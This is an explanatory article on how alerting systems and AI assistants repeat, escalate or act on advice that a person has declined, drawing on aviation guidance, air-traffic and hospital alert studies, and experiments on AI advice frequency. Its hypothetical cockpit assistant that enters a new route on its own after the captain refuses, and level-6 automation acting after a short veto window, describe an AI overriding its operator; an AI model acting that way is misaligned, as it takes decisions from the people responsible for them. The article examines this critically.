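# When an AI keeps insisting: repeated prompts, escalation and the human's right to refuse

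## What it means for an automated system to insist

Many automated systems monitor a situation and advise the person in charge of it. Aircraft alerting systems and control-room alarms have done this for decades, and assistants based on artificial intelligence (AI) now do it too. If the person does not act on the advice, the system can fall silent, repeat the message, present a stronger one, or carry out the action itself. The last three responses can be called insistence, a term that describes the system's behaviour without implying that it wants anything. Most of the evidence on insistence comes from conventional alarms and automation, which contain no AI.

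*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes a research prototype of an AI cockpit assistant that helps a flight crew choose a new destination when the weather deteriorates or an airport closes. It considers runway length, available fuel, distance and passengers' connections. The crew negotiate with the system and remain in charge.

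Suppose a cockpit assistant recommends a diversion. The captain declines because a controller has just told her that the fog at her destination is lifting. Two minutes later the recommendation appears again. If the fuel margin has shrunk in the meantime and the message shows this, the captain has new information to consider. If nothing has changed, she learns only that the system still computes the answer she rejected.

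### Basic terms

An alert is a signal meant to draw a person's attention to a condition. In control rooms, it is usually called an alarm. The US Department of Transportation's *Considerations for Alerting* (2013) collects differing definitions of "alert" from documents of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Some include routine indications, such as a switch light that shows an operating mode, while others cover only abnormal conditions. A false alert announces a condition that does not exist. A nuisance alert is technically correct but inappropriate or unnecessary at that moment, as when the assistant recommends a diversion that the crew are already flying.

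Repetition means giving the same message again without new evidence or added force. Escalation means following an unheeded message with a stronger one, a message to someone else, or an action by the machine. In the captain's case, escalation might be a louder tone, a notice to the airline's operations centre, or a new route that the assistant enters into the flight computer on its own. A second message that reports a smaller fuel margin is not repetition, even if it ends in the same recommendation, because the smaller margin is new evidence.

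A person who acknowledges an alert tells the system that they have noticed it, without necessarily agreeing with it. Suppressing an alert stops it, or just the part meant to get attention, from being presented. For example, the flashing light may go out while the text stays on the screen. Overriding means stopping or reversing an action of the machine, although clinical studies also use the word for dismissing an alert. A non-response means that the person has not reacted and the system has no information about why, whereas in a refusal the person has understood the message and decided against it.

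### Why a person may not comply

The captain might not follow the recommendation because she did not notice it, misunderstood it, did not believe it, or understood it and refused. The system should respond differently in each case.

Pilots can miss a message for ordinary physical reasons. A head-up display is a transparent screen that shows flight data in the pilot's forward view. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), a circular of non-binding guidance for aircraft designers, points out that a pilot looking through one may not see alerts on the instrument panel. Repeating the alert is a sensible remedy, and a better one if the repeat reaches another sense. The circular also lets a system repeat a sound alert that a more urgent one interrupted, provided the condition behind it still exists.

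When a person has misunderstood a warning, the system should give a clearer one. The FAA circular gives the example of a fire warning for one engine that a crew could mistake for a fire in another. That crew may well make the same mistake if the identical warning sounds again. Where one sound has several meanings, the circular calls for a visual or tactile signal that identifies the condition. The diversion assistant might similarly state plainly that the problem is the length of the runway, not the fog.

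People usually disbelieve a system because of their past experience with it. According to the FAA circular, frequent false or nuisance alerts add to a crew's workload and lower its confidence in the alerting system, so the crew may ignore a real alert. Another message without evidence looks just like the earlier ones that proved wrong. The captain would probably find evidence she can check more useful, such as the weather report behind the recommendation and its time of issue.

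A refusal is different from a missed message because the person has received and understood the recommendation. The FAA circular describes the flight crew as ultimately responsible for the operation of the aircraft, so a captain who weighs the recommendation and rejects it is doing her job. Unless the facts change, repeating the message only makes her decide the same question twice. She may be wrong, and some systems escalate for that reason, but repeating the message without new information gives her no grounds to change her mind.

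Repeating the same message therefore suits the person who missed it but serves the others badly. The system can rarely tell these people apart, which makes it difficult to design. Silence is compatible with all four reasons. Pressing an "acknowledge" button suggests that the captain noticed the message, but she may have pressed it out of habit. A "decline" button provides more information, especially if she can give a reason. The reasons also overlap. If she misunderstands the request, she may firmly refuse something the system did not propose.

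### Warning, caution and advisory

Aviation deals with part of this problem before any alert sounds, by fixing how much attention each condition deserves. The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), the certification rule for flight crew alerts on transport aircraft, sorts alerts into three classes by how soon the crew must know about a condition and how soon they must respond.

| Class | Crew must be aware | Crew must respond | Colour |
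|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Yes, but not immediately | Possibly, later | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, for example a light and a sound. An advisory normally uses one, and the FAA circular suggests placing it where the crew will look during a routine scan. Under the circular, time-critical warnings, such as those for windshear (a sudden change in the wind) and approaching ground, need their own voice message or tone, because with a general alarm the pilots would have to look up what was wrong.

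An alert can move between classes. The FAA circular notes that some cautions precede time-critical warnings, as when an aircraft continues towards the ground after a first caution. The warning sounds because the situation has worsened, and it would sound even if the crew had already begun to respond to the caution. To the pilot, this may resemble escalation after an ignored message, but a system that escalates only because nobody has answered is not reporting a worse situation. The diversion assistant could escalate for either reason, raising its recommendation from an advisory to a caution when fuel falls below a set margin or after the captain's second refusal. The first is much easier to defend under the FAA's scheme, which bases urgency on the condition, not on whether the captain agrees.

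### Ten levels of automation

The alert classes concern messages. For the question of who decides and who acts, researchers often turn to a scale that Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed in a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in 2000, and in that form it runs roughly as follows:

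1. The computer offers no help, and the human decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the human approves.
6. It allows the human a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. It acts, and then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if the computer so decides.
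10. It decides and acts without regard to the human.

Level 6 matters most for a person who has not complied. If the captain says nothing, the system does nothing at level 5 but turns the aircraft at level 6. Whether she missed the message, misread it or thought it not worth answering, the system proceeds as it would have with her consent. Only an objection that she makes in time, and that the system registers, will stop it.

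The veto's usefulness therefore depends on how long a person has to use it. The EUROCONTROL paper mentions that a sudden event can startle a pilot and disrupt thinking for about 20 seconds. A ten-second veto period that began at such a moment would expire before the pilot could properly use it. Still, the arrangement spares people from approving every routine step. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes another such prototype, a digital assistant for controllers who run an airport tower remotely. It takes over repetitive tasks and can perform certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. This seems reasonable for routine work that a controller is already watching, but harder to justify for a change of destination.

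The scale is a limited guide to insistence. According to a chapter published by O'Reilly, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the idea that a system is either automated or not. Critics later complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it, though the original work had never set out to do so. The scale also does not measure how often a system repeats a suggestion. An assistant that suggests a diversion once and one that suggests it every ten seconds both sit at level 4, although the second is far harder to refuse. Escalation does appear on the scale, as a move from level 4 to level 6 or 7 during one disagreement.

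### What designers have proposed

Designers have known for some time that unwelcome offers of help have drawbacks. Research on human-computer etiquette starts from the observation that people expect a complex machine to behave as a person in the same role would. Etiquette here means behaviour that fits the role, which need not be polite. A good butler's manners may suit a home computer but be quite wrong for a pilot. One test is to imagine the system as a human assistant who can communicate only through its screen and speaker, and to ask what colleagues would think of that assistant's behaviour. An experiment by Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller found that etiquette affects how much people trust automation.

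Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), put similar ideas into working software. His twelve principles for programs that share the initiative with their users include considering the user's attention when timing an interruption, providing natural ways to reject help, and letting an unanswered offer time out. His test system, LookOut, read incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. If the user said "no" or "go away", an animated character nodded and disappeared. If the user did not answer, the character waited, made an apologetic gesture and then left. It waited longer when the system had estimated that the user was more likely to want help, or when it picked up sounds such as "hmmm". LookOut thus distinguished refusal from non-response, although it withdrew in both cases.

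Horvitz also gave a rule for deciding whether to act at all. Let p be the probability that the user wants the service. Let B be the benefit of acting, compared with not acting, when the user does want it, and let C be the cost of acting when the user does not. Acting has the higher expected value when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which gives a threshold of

p* = C / (B + C).

If a needless interruption does as much harm as a useful one does good, the system should act only when p is above 0.5. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold falls to 0.1. A refusal is evidence that the user does not want the service, so p should fall before a second attempt, and without fresh evidence it may well stay below the threshold. The result depends heavily on C. A designer who counts only the few seconds lost to each interruption, and leaves out any damage to the credibility of later messages,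 will set the threshold too low.

Twenty years later, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, reduced 168 candidates to 18 guidelines, eight of which correspond to Horvitz's principles. One asks designers to make unwanted AI services easy to dismiss or ignore, and Microsoft, where most of the team worked, includes it in its guidance for designers. The team asked 49 design practitioners to examine 20 products, mainly to test whether the guidelines were relevant and clear. As an example of this guideline, one participant pointed to a shopping feature that sat low on the page and was easy to scroll past. The study is good evidence that practitioners recognise the problem, but it does not establish that easy dismissal leads to better decisions. The guideline's wording also leaves open whether a service may come back after the user dismisses it.

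### Two opposite dangers

An office program like LookOut can make one offer and then withdraw it, because a missed calendar entry does little harm. A stall warning, which alerts pilots that the wings are about to lose lift, has to continue. If it stops before the crew notices it, they are as badly off as if they had no warning at all.

A warning that never stops is also dangerous, because it keeps distracting the crew after they have understood it, when they need to deal with the problem, and it may drown out other sounds. To address both dangers, guidance compiled by the US Department of Transportation (2013) says that the distinctive tones for time-critical conditions should repeat, and that the crew should not be able to cancel them while the condition lasts, unless the sound interferes with the crew's ability to respond. The exception is hard to apply because the designer has to judge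 beforehand when a sound will begin to hinder the crew.

Repeated prompts from the diversion assistant are easier to justify than those from the calendar but harder to justify than a stall warning, and how justified they are changes during the flight. With two hours of spare fuel, the captain's refusal can stand until there is something new to report. Repeating the prompt is much easier to justify when only ten minutes are left, though the captain may still have information about the destination that the system lacks.

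## What a repeated alert tells people, and why they stop responding

Probability theory can quantify how much weight a captain who has refused one alert should give to a second. It also explains much of how pilots, controllers and clinicians respond to alerts, although people dismiss alerts for other reasons too, some of them good.

### How often an alert is true

The positive predictive value of an alerting system is the share of its alerts that are true, or, for a single alert, the probability that the fault exists given that the alert has sounded. It depends on how often the fault is present (the base rate), how often the sensor alerts when the fault is present (the detection rate), and how often it alerts when there is no fault (the false-alert rate).

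Write F for a fault and A for an alert. There are two ways to calculate the probability that a check turns up both. One multiplies the probability of a fault by the probability of an alert given a fault. The other multiplies the probability of an alert by the probability of a fault given an alert. Both must give the same result:

P(A) × P(F | A) = P(F) × P(A | F)

Dividing by P(A) gives Bayes' rule. Every alert occurs either with a fault or without one, so P(A) is the sum of those two cases:

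P(F | A) = P(F) × P(A | F) / [P(F) × P(A | F) + P(no F) × P(A | no F)]

Take a fault that is present in 1 of 1,000 checks, and a sensor that detects 99% of faults but also gives an alert in 5% of the checks where nothing is wrong. Then

P(F | A) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 0.00099 / 0.05094 ≈ 0.019.

An alert from this sensor is true about 1.9% of the time. In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, and the sensor detects 99 of them. In the other 99,900 checks, it gives 4,995 false alerts. The operator therefore receives about 50 false alerts for every true one, because faults are so rare.

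A sensor that caught every fault would raise the figure only to 2.0%, whereas cutting the false-alert rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to about 17%. Designers still often accept false alerts. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the large number of false alerts in safety-related work to a fail-safe approach, in which designers set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible.

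An alert that leaves the chance of a fault at only 1.9% is still useful, because it has raised that chance nearly twentyfold from 0.1%. Under the threshold rule that Horvitz proposed for offers of help, responding is worthwhile when the loss it could prevent is more than about 50 times the loss it would cause. If the fault could stop an engine, glancing at a second gauge easily meets that test, but shutting the engine down because of the alert alone may not.

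Some real systems do worse than the example. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 short-term conflict alerts from a system for upper airspace in western Africa. These alerts are meant to be one of the last safeguards against a collision. Experts reviewed the 11 months of records and classified 313 of the alerts as false, a positive predictive value of about 0.6%.

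### What a second alert adds

The effect of a second alert is easier to calculate with odds, which are the probability that a fault exists divided by the probability that it does not. A base rate of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if there is a fault divided by the probability of seeing it if there is none. The first alert has a ratio of 0.99 / 0.05 = 19.8, so it raises the odds to 19.8 to 999, which is the same 1.9% probability as before.

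Suppose the system sounds the alert again from the same sensor reading. Because that reading has already crossed the threshold, the repeat is certain whether or not there is a fault. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the chance of a fault stays at 1.9% however many times the alert repeats. An alert from an independent second sensor of equal quality would multiply the odds by 19.8 again and raise the chance of a fault to about 28%.

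| What follows the first alert | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| The same alert, from the same reading | 1 | 1.9% |
| An alert from a new reading by the same sensor, if half of its false alerts recur | About 2 | 3.8% |
| An alert from an independent second sensor | 19.8 | 28% |
| No alert from an independent second sensor | About 0.01 | 0.02% |

Two sources are independent only if an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. Two probes that ice up in the same cloud are not independent, and neither are two forecasts that use the same faulty observation. When sources share some of their errors, a second alert adds some evidence, but much less than an alert from an independent source would.

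When the cockpit assistant recalculates a diversion from unchanged weather and fuel figures, it is likewise repeating an alert based on the same reading, even if the time stamp is new. A fresh weather report from another source would be more like a second sensor. A well-designed assistant would withdraw its recommendation if the new report contradicted it.

A continuing alert can be informative if the system keeps measuring and false alerts tend to clear within seconds while real problems last. An alert that is still sounding after a minute is then more likely to be true than a new one. The evidence comes from the continued measurements, so the display would have to make clear that the system has taken them. Otherwise the operator cannot tell whether the system is still detecting the condition or only repeating the message.

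### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

An alerting system also provides information when it is silent. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) suggested that users' trust in a warning system might have two dimensions, which he called compliance and reliance. Compliance is the tendency to act when an alert sounds, and reliance is the tendency to carry on as if all were well when no alert sounds. He worked out the distinction in a later article, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

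A person who went by the evidence would base compliance on the positive predictive value and reliance on the share of silent checks in which there is no fault. The two values can differ greatly. In the worked example, only about 1 in 95,000 silent checks misses a fault, so the operator would be right to get on with other work while the sensor is quiet. The operator would also be right to look at another instrument before acting on an alert.

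People can keep responding to warnings even when they have good reason to ignore them. In Meyer's 2001 experiment, students did a visual detection task that resembled controlling a production process, while an indicator gave them warnings of varying validity. The students only partly adjusted their responses to the validity, and they kept responding to warnings with no validity until the end of the experiment. They found these especially hard to ignore when the display combined the warning with the information they had to judge. A captain who knows that a repeated prompt contains nothing new will therefore probably still spend some effort disregarding it if it covers part of her map.

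The two tendencies also affect each other. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms do more damage than misses. In experiments on this question, false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance. A likely reason is that every false alarm exposes the system's weakness, while many misses go unnoticed. If so, pointless alerts do more harm than the calculation suggests, because they also make people trust the system's silence less, even though its silence may be more accurate than its alerts.

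Both terms describe only behaviour. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* recommends them because they do not assume that trust, or a lack of it, causes the behaviour. Low compliance can also mean, for example, that the person had already dealt with the problem.

### The "cry wolf" effect

If most alerts are false, people may respond more slowly to the true ones, or not at all. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect, after the fable of the shepherd boy whose false alarms led people to ignore him when a wolf came. People usually learn this response from experience. An operator who has checked fifty alerts and found nothing has some reason to take the next one less seriously, even though it may be true.

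Laboratory studies have produced the effect, though not consistently. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots performed a tracking task similar to flying while they watched a traffic display for possible conflicts. When more of the alerts were false, the pilots complied with them less. They also did better on the tracking task, presumably because the alerts took less of their attention. Measuring only response rates would not have revealed this benefit of ignoring poor alerts.

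Results from driving are less clear. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes an experiment in which participants ignored the warning sounds whether their reliability was high or low. It also notes that some simulator studies found lower compliance when false alarms were common, while others found that the false-alarm rate made little difference. In one case false alarms even helped, because people who had learned to ignore an unreliable system suffered less when it failed to warn them of a hazard.

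The best-known evidence against a general cry wolf effect comes from working air traffic controllers. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, analysed radar data around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed its path in response, how long the response took, and whether the aircraft lost separation, meaning they came closer together than the rules allow. Although 47% of the alerts were false, facilities with higher false-alert rates did not have more missed or delayed responses to true alerts, or more losses of separation. Controllers had often responded before the alert sounded.

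An earlier report for the FAA, *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), also found that controllers did not respond to most alerts. Many alerts were so brief that either the controller had already solved the problem or it had resolved itself. When controllers did act, they most often did so before the alert. This timing shows that many of the alerts came too late to be useful, so the low response rate alone is not enough to show alert fatigue.

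The controllers' continuous view of traffic on radar probably explains much of this result. An alert is only one of their sources, and they can check it in moments. An operator who learns of a fault only when the alarm sounds has no such view, and the cry wolf effect may well be stronger there. The 2009 comparison also covers only five facilities, and the researchers could not assign false-alert rates to them at random, so other differences between the facilities may have masked an effect.

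Despite this finding, nuisance alerts may still do harm. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of minimum safe altitude warnings in en route control were nuisances. They inferred this from how long alerts lasted, how many received a response and when the response came. The method is reasonable, but if a controller wrongly ignored an alert, it may count that alert as a nuisance. Allendoerfer and colleagues had already warned that high nuisance rates might desensitise controllers. They recommended better alert algorithms, several levels of urgency and better ways to suppress alerts.

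### What hospital records show

Hospitals and clinics provide far more data, because their software records each alert and the clinician's response. Some alerts appear when a doctor orders a drug that can conflict with the patient's allergies or other medicines. Others are reminders of recommended care, such as a vaccination. These systems mostly apply fixed rules and are not AI.

After two decades of development, clinicians still override, or dismiss, most of these alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier review in which the share ranged from 49% to 96%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same range, 46.2% to 96.2%, across 23 studies. In the hospital described in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction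 Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, clinicians overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts.

Ancker and colleagues studied the role of repetition using records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records covered about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. They counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient in the same year. For the typical clinician, about 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts were repeats.

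Clinicians accepted a smaller share of reminders when they received more of them. The likelihood of acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. Two additional reminders per visit would therefore go with an acceptance rate about half as high (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Clinicians with an above-average share of repeats accepted 17.0% of their reminders, compared with 25.4% for the rest. The pattern for drug alerts was similar but weaker, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of these and the rate had little room to fall.

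The records also show that clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time it appeared for a patient overrode 87.9% of its later appearances for that patient, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it the first time. With drug alerts, they overrode 99.9% of repeats after overriding the first. Of the clinical data, these figures come closest to the captain's situation, though the repeats could be months apart, and some may have followed a real change in the patient's condition.

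The study was observational and compared clinicians with one another, so it does not prove that repeated reminders cause people to stop responding. Clinicians who receive many reminders may have patients with more complicated illnesses, and therefore more reasons to depart from standard advice. The researchers adjusted for the number of illnesses and the results held, but they had no information on time pressure, interruptions or the severity of the drug interactions.

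### Habituation and overload

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for "alert fatigue", the decline in people's response to alerts. One is habituation, which they call desensitisation, where people respond less to an alert simply because they have received it many times. The other is overload, where people receive so much information that they can no longer sort useful alerts from useless ones. Overload is more extreme in the alarm floods of industrial control rooms, and people under heavy load may even fail to hear an alarm.

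If habituation were the main cause, responses to a new alert should begin high and then decline. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found that pattern in only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65. That decline was probably due more to the season, since later in the winter more patients would already have had the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders are a small sample, and in earlier research the team cites, clinicians' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

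The evidence for overload is stronger but also mixed. As expected, acceptance fell as the number of reminders per visit and the share of repeats rose. It did not fall as clinicians saw more patients, so a busy schedule alone does not seem to be the cause. Ancker and colleagues also acknowledge research that found no link between the volume of alerts and the override rate. Part of the disagreement may come from the quality of the research. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that most studies did not meet its quality criteria. Only 21.4% of the before-and-after studies accounted for the season, which also complicated the flu reminder results.

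The distinction matters to designers because the remedies differ. A new colour or sound might get people to respond again to an alert they have grown used to, but in an overloaded clinic it would only make one more thing stand out. The remedy there is to send fewer alerts. When one hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. They still overrode most alerts, which suggests that volume was only part of the problem.

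Timing is another reason people stop responding. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record. One said they opened it "with a very specific goal" and the alert was about something else. The reminders in the New York records generally appeared at that moment too. A clinician who dismissed one might have accepted the same advice ten minutes later.

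### When dismissing the alert is correct

Clinicians sometimes read an alert and rightly decide not to follow it, which neither habituation nor overload explains. Poly and colleagues collected studies in which reviewers, usually pharmacists or physicians, checked whether each override was justified. Depending on the study, the reviewers judged 63.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate for drug allergy alerts, and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. The ranges are wide partly because each study set its own criteria, but they also show that the override rate is a poor measure of the quality of the decisions.

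The most common reasons clinicians gave for overriding alerts were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* found that the odds of clinicians accepting an interaction alert were about 97% lower if the patient had already taken the drug, which the second reason helps explain. This could look like fatigue with a familiar warning, but one would also expect it of careful clinicians, since a patient's history of taking two drugs together without trouble is relevant evidence that may not be included in the software's checks.

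Dismissing alerts can do harm even when each dismissal is correct, because it can become routine. The trade news site Fierce Healthcare reported the case of a two-year-old boy with a recorded allergy to sulfonamide antibiotics. Staff overrode more than 100 allergy alerts to give him alternative medicines. When a new allergy alert appeared, they overlooked it and kept giving him an unsuitable drug. His condition worsened and he later died. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it shows why a high rate of justified overrides should not reassure a hospital. Those overrides mean that many alerts were unnecessary, which makes it harder for staff to notice one that matters.

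In five of the 23 studies, researchers also looked at harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events. Some of the dismissed alerts were therefore worth heeding, so hospitals look for ways to make alerts harder to dismiss.

### An alert that was hard to refuse

A team led by Brian Strom at the University of Pennsylvania tested one such way in a randomised trial. The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter. The interaction was therefore a better candidate for a forceful alert than most, judged by positive predictive value.

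An ordinary alert, or soft stop, informs the clinician but lets the order proceed, while a hard stop blocks it. The team used a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, through a deliberately inconvenient procedure, that the patient needed both drugs. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to this alert or to the hospitals' existing practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. They counted a success when the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes.

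This happened after 57.2% of the alerts in the nearly hard stop group (111 of 194) and 13.5% of those in the comparison group (20 of 148). But the university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the nearly hard stop group had to wait for a drug they needed, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. The delays lasted up to three days, according to the International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine says none of the four was harmed.

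The ethics board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the new alert was so obviously better that leaving any patients with the old practice would be unethical. The board had not foreseen that the alert would also hinder correct orders. About 300 patients a year at the university's hospitals still receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, such as treating HIV. The alert gave clinicians no new information about the patient. It made refusing more laborious, which discouraged clinicians who were right to refuse as well as those who were mistaken.

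The trial shows that higher compliance is not in itself evidence of better care. A strong alert may still be justified despite the four delays if it prevents enough serious bleeding, but a measure that covers only the ten minutes after an alert can't show whether it does.

### When the alerts come from an AI

Research on AI assistants has begun to treat people's attention as something a system can use up. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) built a mathematical model of a user who receives advice over many decisions. The user's engagement is the probability that they follow the AI's advice. Each piece of unneeded advice reduces it by 30%, and each piece that saves them from a mistake closes 30% of the gap between its current value and 1.

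With these values, a fully engaged user's engagement falls to 0.17 (0.7⁵) after five redundant messages in a row. One useful message brings it back to 0.42. The AI cannot observe engagement directly, so it estimates it from the user's results when deciding whether to speak. Under Horvitz's rule, the designer had to assign a number to the harm of an unwanted interruption. In this model, that harm follows from the mistakes the user makes after they stop listening.

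Steyvers and Mayer simulated 100 decisions that alternated between familiar and unfamiliar situations, without using human data. The simulated users were right 85% of the time when the AI always gave advice, 77% when it never did, and 91% when it withheld advice only in familiar situations. The advantage of withholding advice disappeared when users were right only 80% of the time in familiar situations, because the best policy was then to always advise them. The simulation also assumed that the AI is never wrong and that users can tell when they did not need its advice, although real users often cannot tell.

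Mayer and Steyvers then tested a deliberately annoying AI assistant in an experiment with 198 people, reported in a conference poster, *A Cognitive Framework for Strategic AI Communication*. In each of 40 trials, participants watched a moving grid and judged which column produced the most black squares. Some had no AI, and some could ask for its help. For the others, help popped up unasked, either in every trial, in a random half or in the hardest half. The AI was right 80% of the time, and each pop-up made participants wait six seconds before they could respond.

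The more pop-ups participants had received recently, the more likely they were to switch the AI off. The difficulty of the task predicted whether they would switch it back on. Groups with an AI gave fewer correct answers per minute than the group without one, though the researchers calculated that well-judged use of the AI would have produced significantly more. Participants followed the advice too often in easy trials and too rarely in hard ones.

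The experiment tested frequent advice rather than repeated advice, since each pop-up related to a new trial. The six-second wait also makes it hard to tell whether participants objected to the interruption or to the lost time. A brief note at the edge of the screen might have annoyed them much less. Still, both this result and the clinical records indicate that unrequested messages make people less willing to receive more of them.

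If people stop paying attention to an AI that advises too often, they might pay more attention if it sometimes stays silent. Testing this requires varying how often an AI stays silent, then measuring how people respond to the same later advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, in which participants made eight decisions. During the first six, the AI either advised on every task or withheld its advice on some. The last two measured whether participants accepted its recommendations. Participants knew in advance which kind of AI they had, so any difference might come from what they had read about the system as well as from its silence. The experiment also took only about 15 minutes, so it cannot show how attention changes over months of use.

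Switching an assistant off has more lasting consequences than dismissing a message. *Please Don't Turn Me Off* (Mayer, 2026) reports that participants tended to switch off an AI whose advice seemed irrelevant and were slow to switch it on again even where it clearly helped. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerting, and in some of them hospital staff had deliberately disabled conventional alarms. A user who forgets that a system is off may take its silence as a sign that it has found nothing wrong.

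## How people react when a machine presses them

People who leave an insistent system switched on may still do worse at their task, trust the system less, or give in to its recommendation. Researchers have measured all of these reactions to systems that interrupted, scolded or argued, but not to one that only repeated a recommendation the person had refused.

### Advice that interrupts and hurries

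In 2004 Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller tested whether an assistant's manners matter in work where mistakes can be catastrophic. In a flight simulator, 16 participants, some of them pilots, flew with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while an automated aid with no face or voice monitored the engines. When the aid detected a possible fault, it displayed a text message listing the readings to check. For example, a message might contain a warning that an engine's pressure ratio was nearing its limit and a request to compare the ratio with the exhaust temperature.

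Parasuraman and Miller varied how often the aid's advice was correct (6 or 8 of every 10 faults) and whether its style was patient or impatient. The patient aid gave a five-second notice before its advice, gave no advice if the participant was already checking the right readings, and made its next request only after the participant had finished with the current one. The impatient aid gave advice without notice, even when participants were already doing what it asked, and urged the next check before they had finished.

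Participants diagnosed more faults correctly when the advice was more reliable, and also when it was patient. With patient advice that was right 6 times in 10, they did almost as well as with impatient advice that was right 8 times in 10, and the difference was not statistically significant. Their ratings of trust followed the same pattern. Participants did best with advice that was both patient and reliable.

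Many of the impatient messages were nuisance alerts, which told people to do what they were already doing, so the harm might have come from this redundancy or from the interruption itself. To find out which, Parasuraman and Miller ran a control group of four people, who were interrupted with general reminders to keep flying well but not to forget the engines. Some reminders appeared without notice, whatever the participant was doing. Others came with a warning, or not at all if the participant was busy with a diagnosis. Reliability still affected diagnosis and trust, but the intrusiveness of the reminders had no significant effect on either. The researchers concluded that people can ignore a general reminder fairly easily, but that a specific instruction to do what they are already doing feels like being told to hurry up.

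That explanation is plausible, but four people are too few to establish that general interruptions are harmless. Parasuraman and Miller called their results preliminary and noted the small sample. The impatient style also combined a lack of notice, redundancy and hurrying, so the experiment cannot show which of these caused the harm. The participants who received redundant instructions were already complying with them. A captain who has declined a diversion might find a repeated prompt more irritating than they did, or dismiss it more easily because she has already made up her mind.

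### Holding messages back

A system might help by holding back messages that would arrive at a bad time. Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2012), in *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System*, tried this with a wearable system that used brain and heart signals to estimate how busy a soldier was. When the soldier was overloaded, the system sent low-priority radio messages to a handheld screen as text and announced urgent ones with a louder tone. It returned to normal only after the workload had fallen and the soldier had read the waiting messages and pressed a button to confirm this.

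Eight men without military experience tested the system outdoors. Each played a platoon leader while walking a set route. They kept count of the soldiers and civilians reported to them, directed three imaginary squads, and solved arithmetic problems that interrupted them twice a minute. They received nearly nine messages a minute in the busy condition and about four in the quiet one.

When the participants were busy, they kept count and directed the squads significantly more accurately with the system than without it. They also responded to the arithmetic alerts in 3.8 seconds instead of 8.6, but this difference was not statistically significant in such a small group. The system made no significant difference in the quiet condition.

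Despite the improvement, the participants took in less from the low-priority messages, which described the overall situation. After each busy trial they answered three questions about these messages. They got 30% right when they had heard the messages over the radio, and none right when the system had diverted them to the screen. They could have read the texts at any time but chose to attend to more urgent tasks. Logging problems left usable answers from only five of the eight men, so the exact figures mean little, but it is easy to believe that busy people leave such messages unread.

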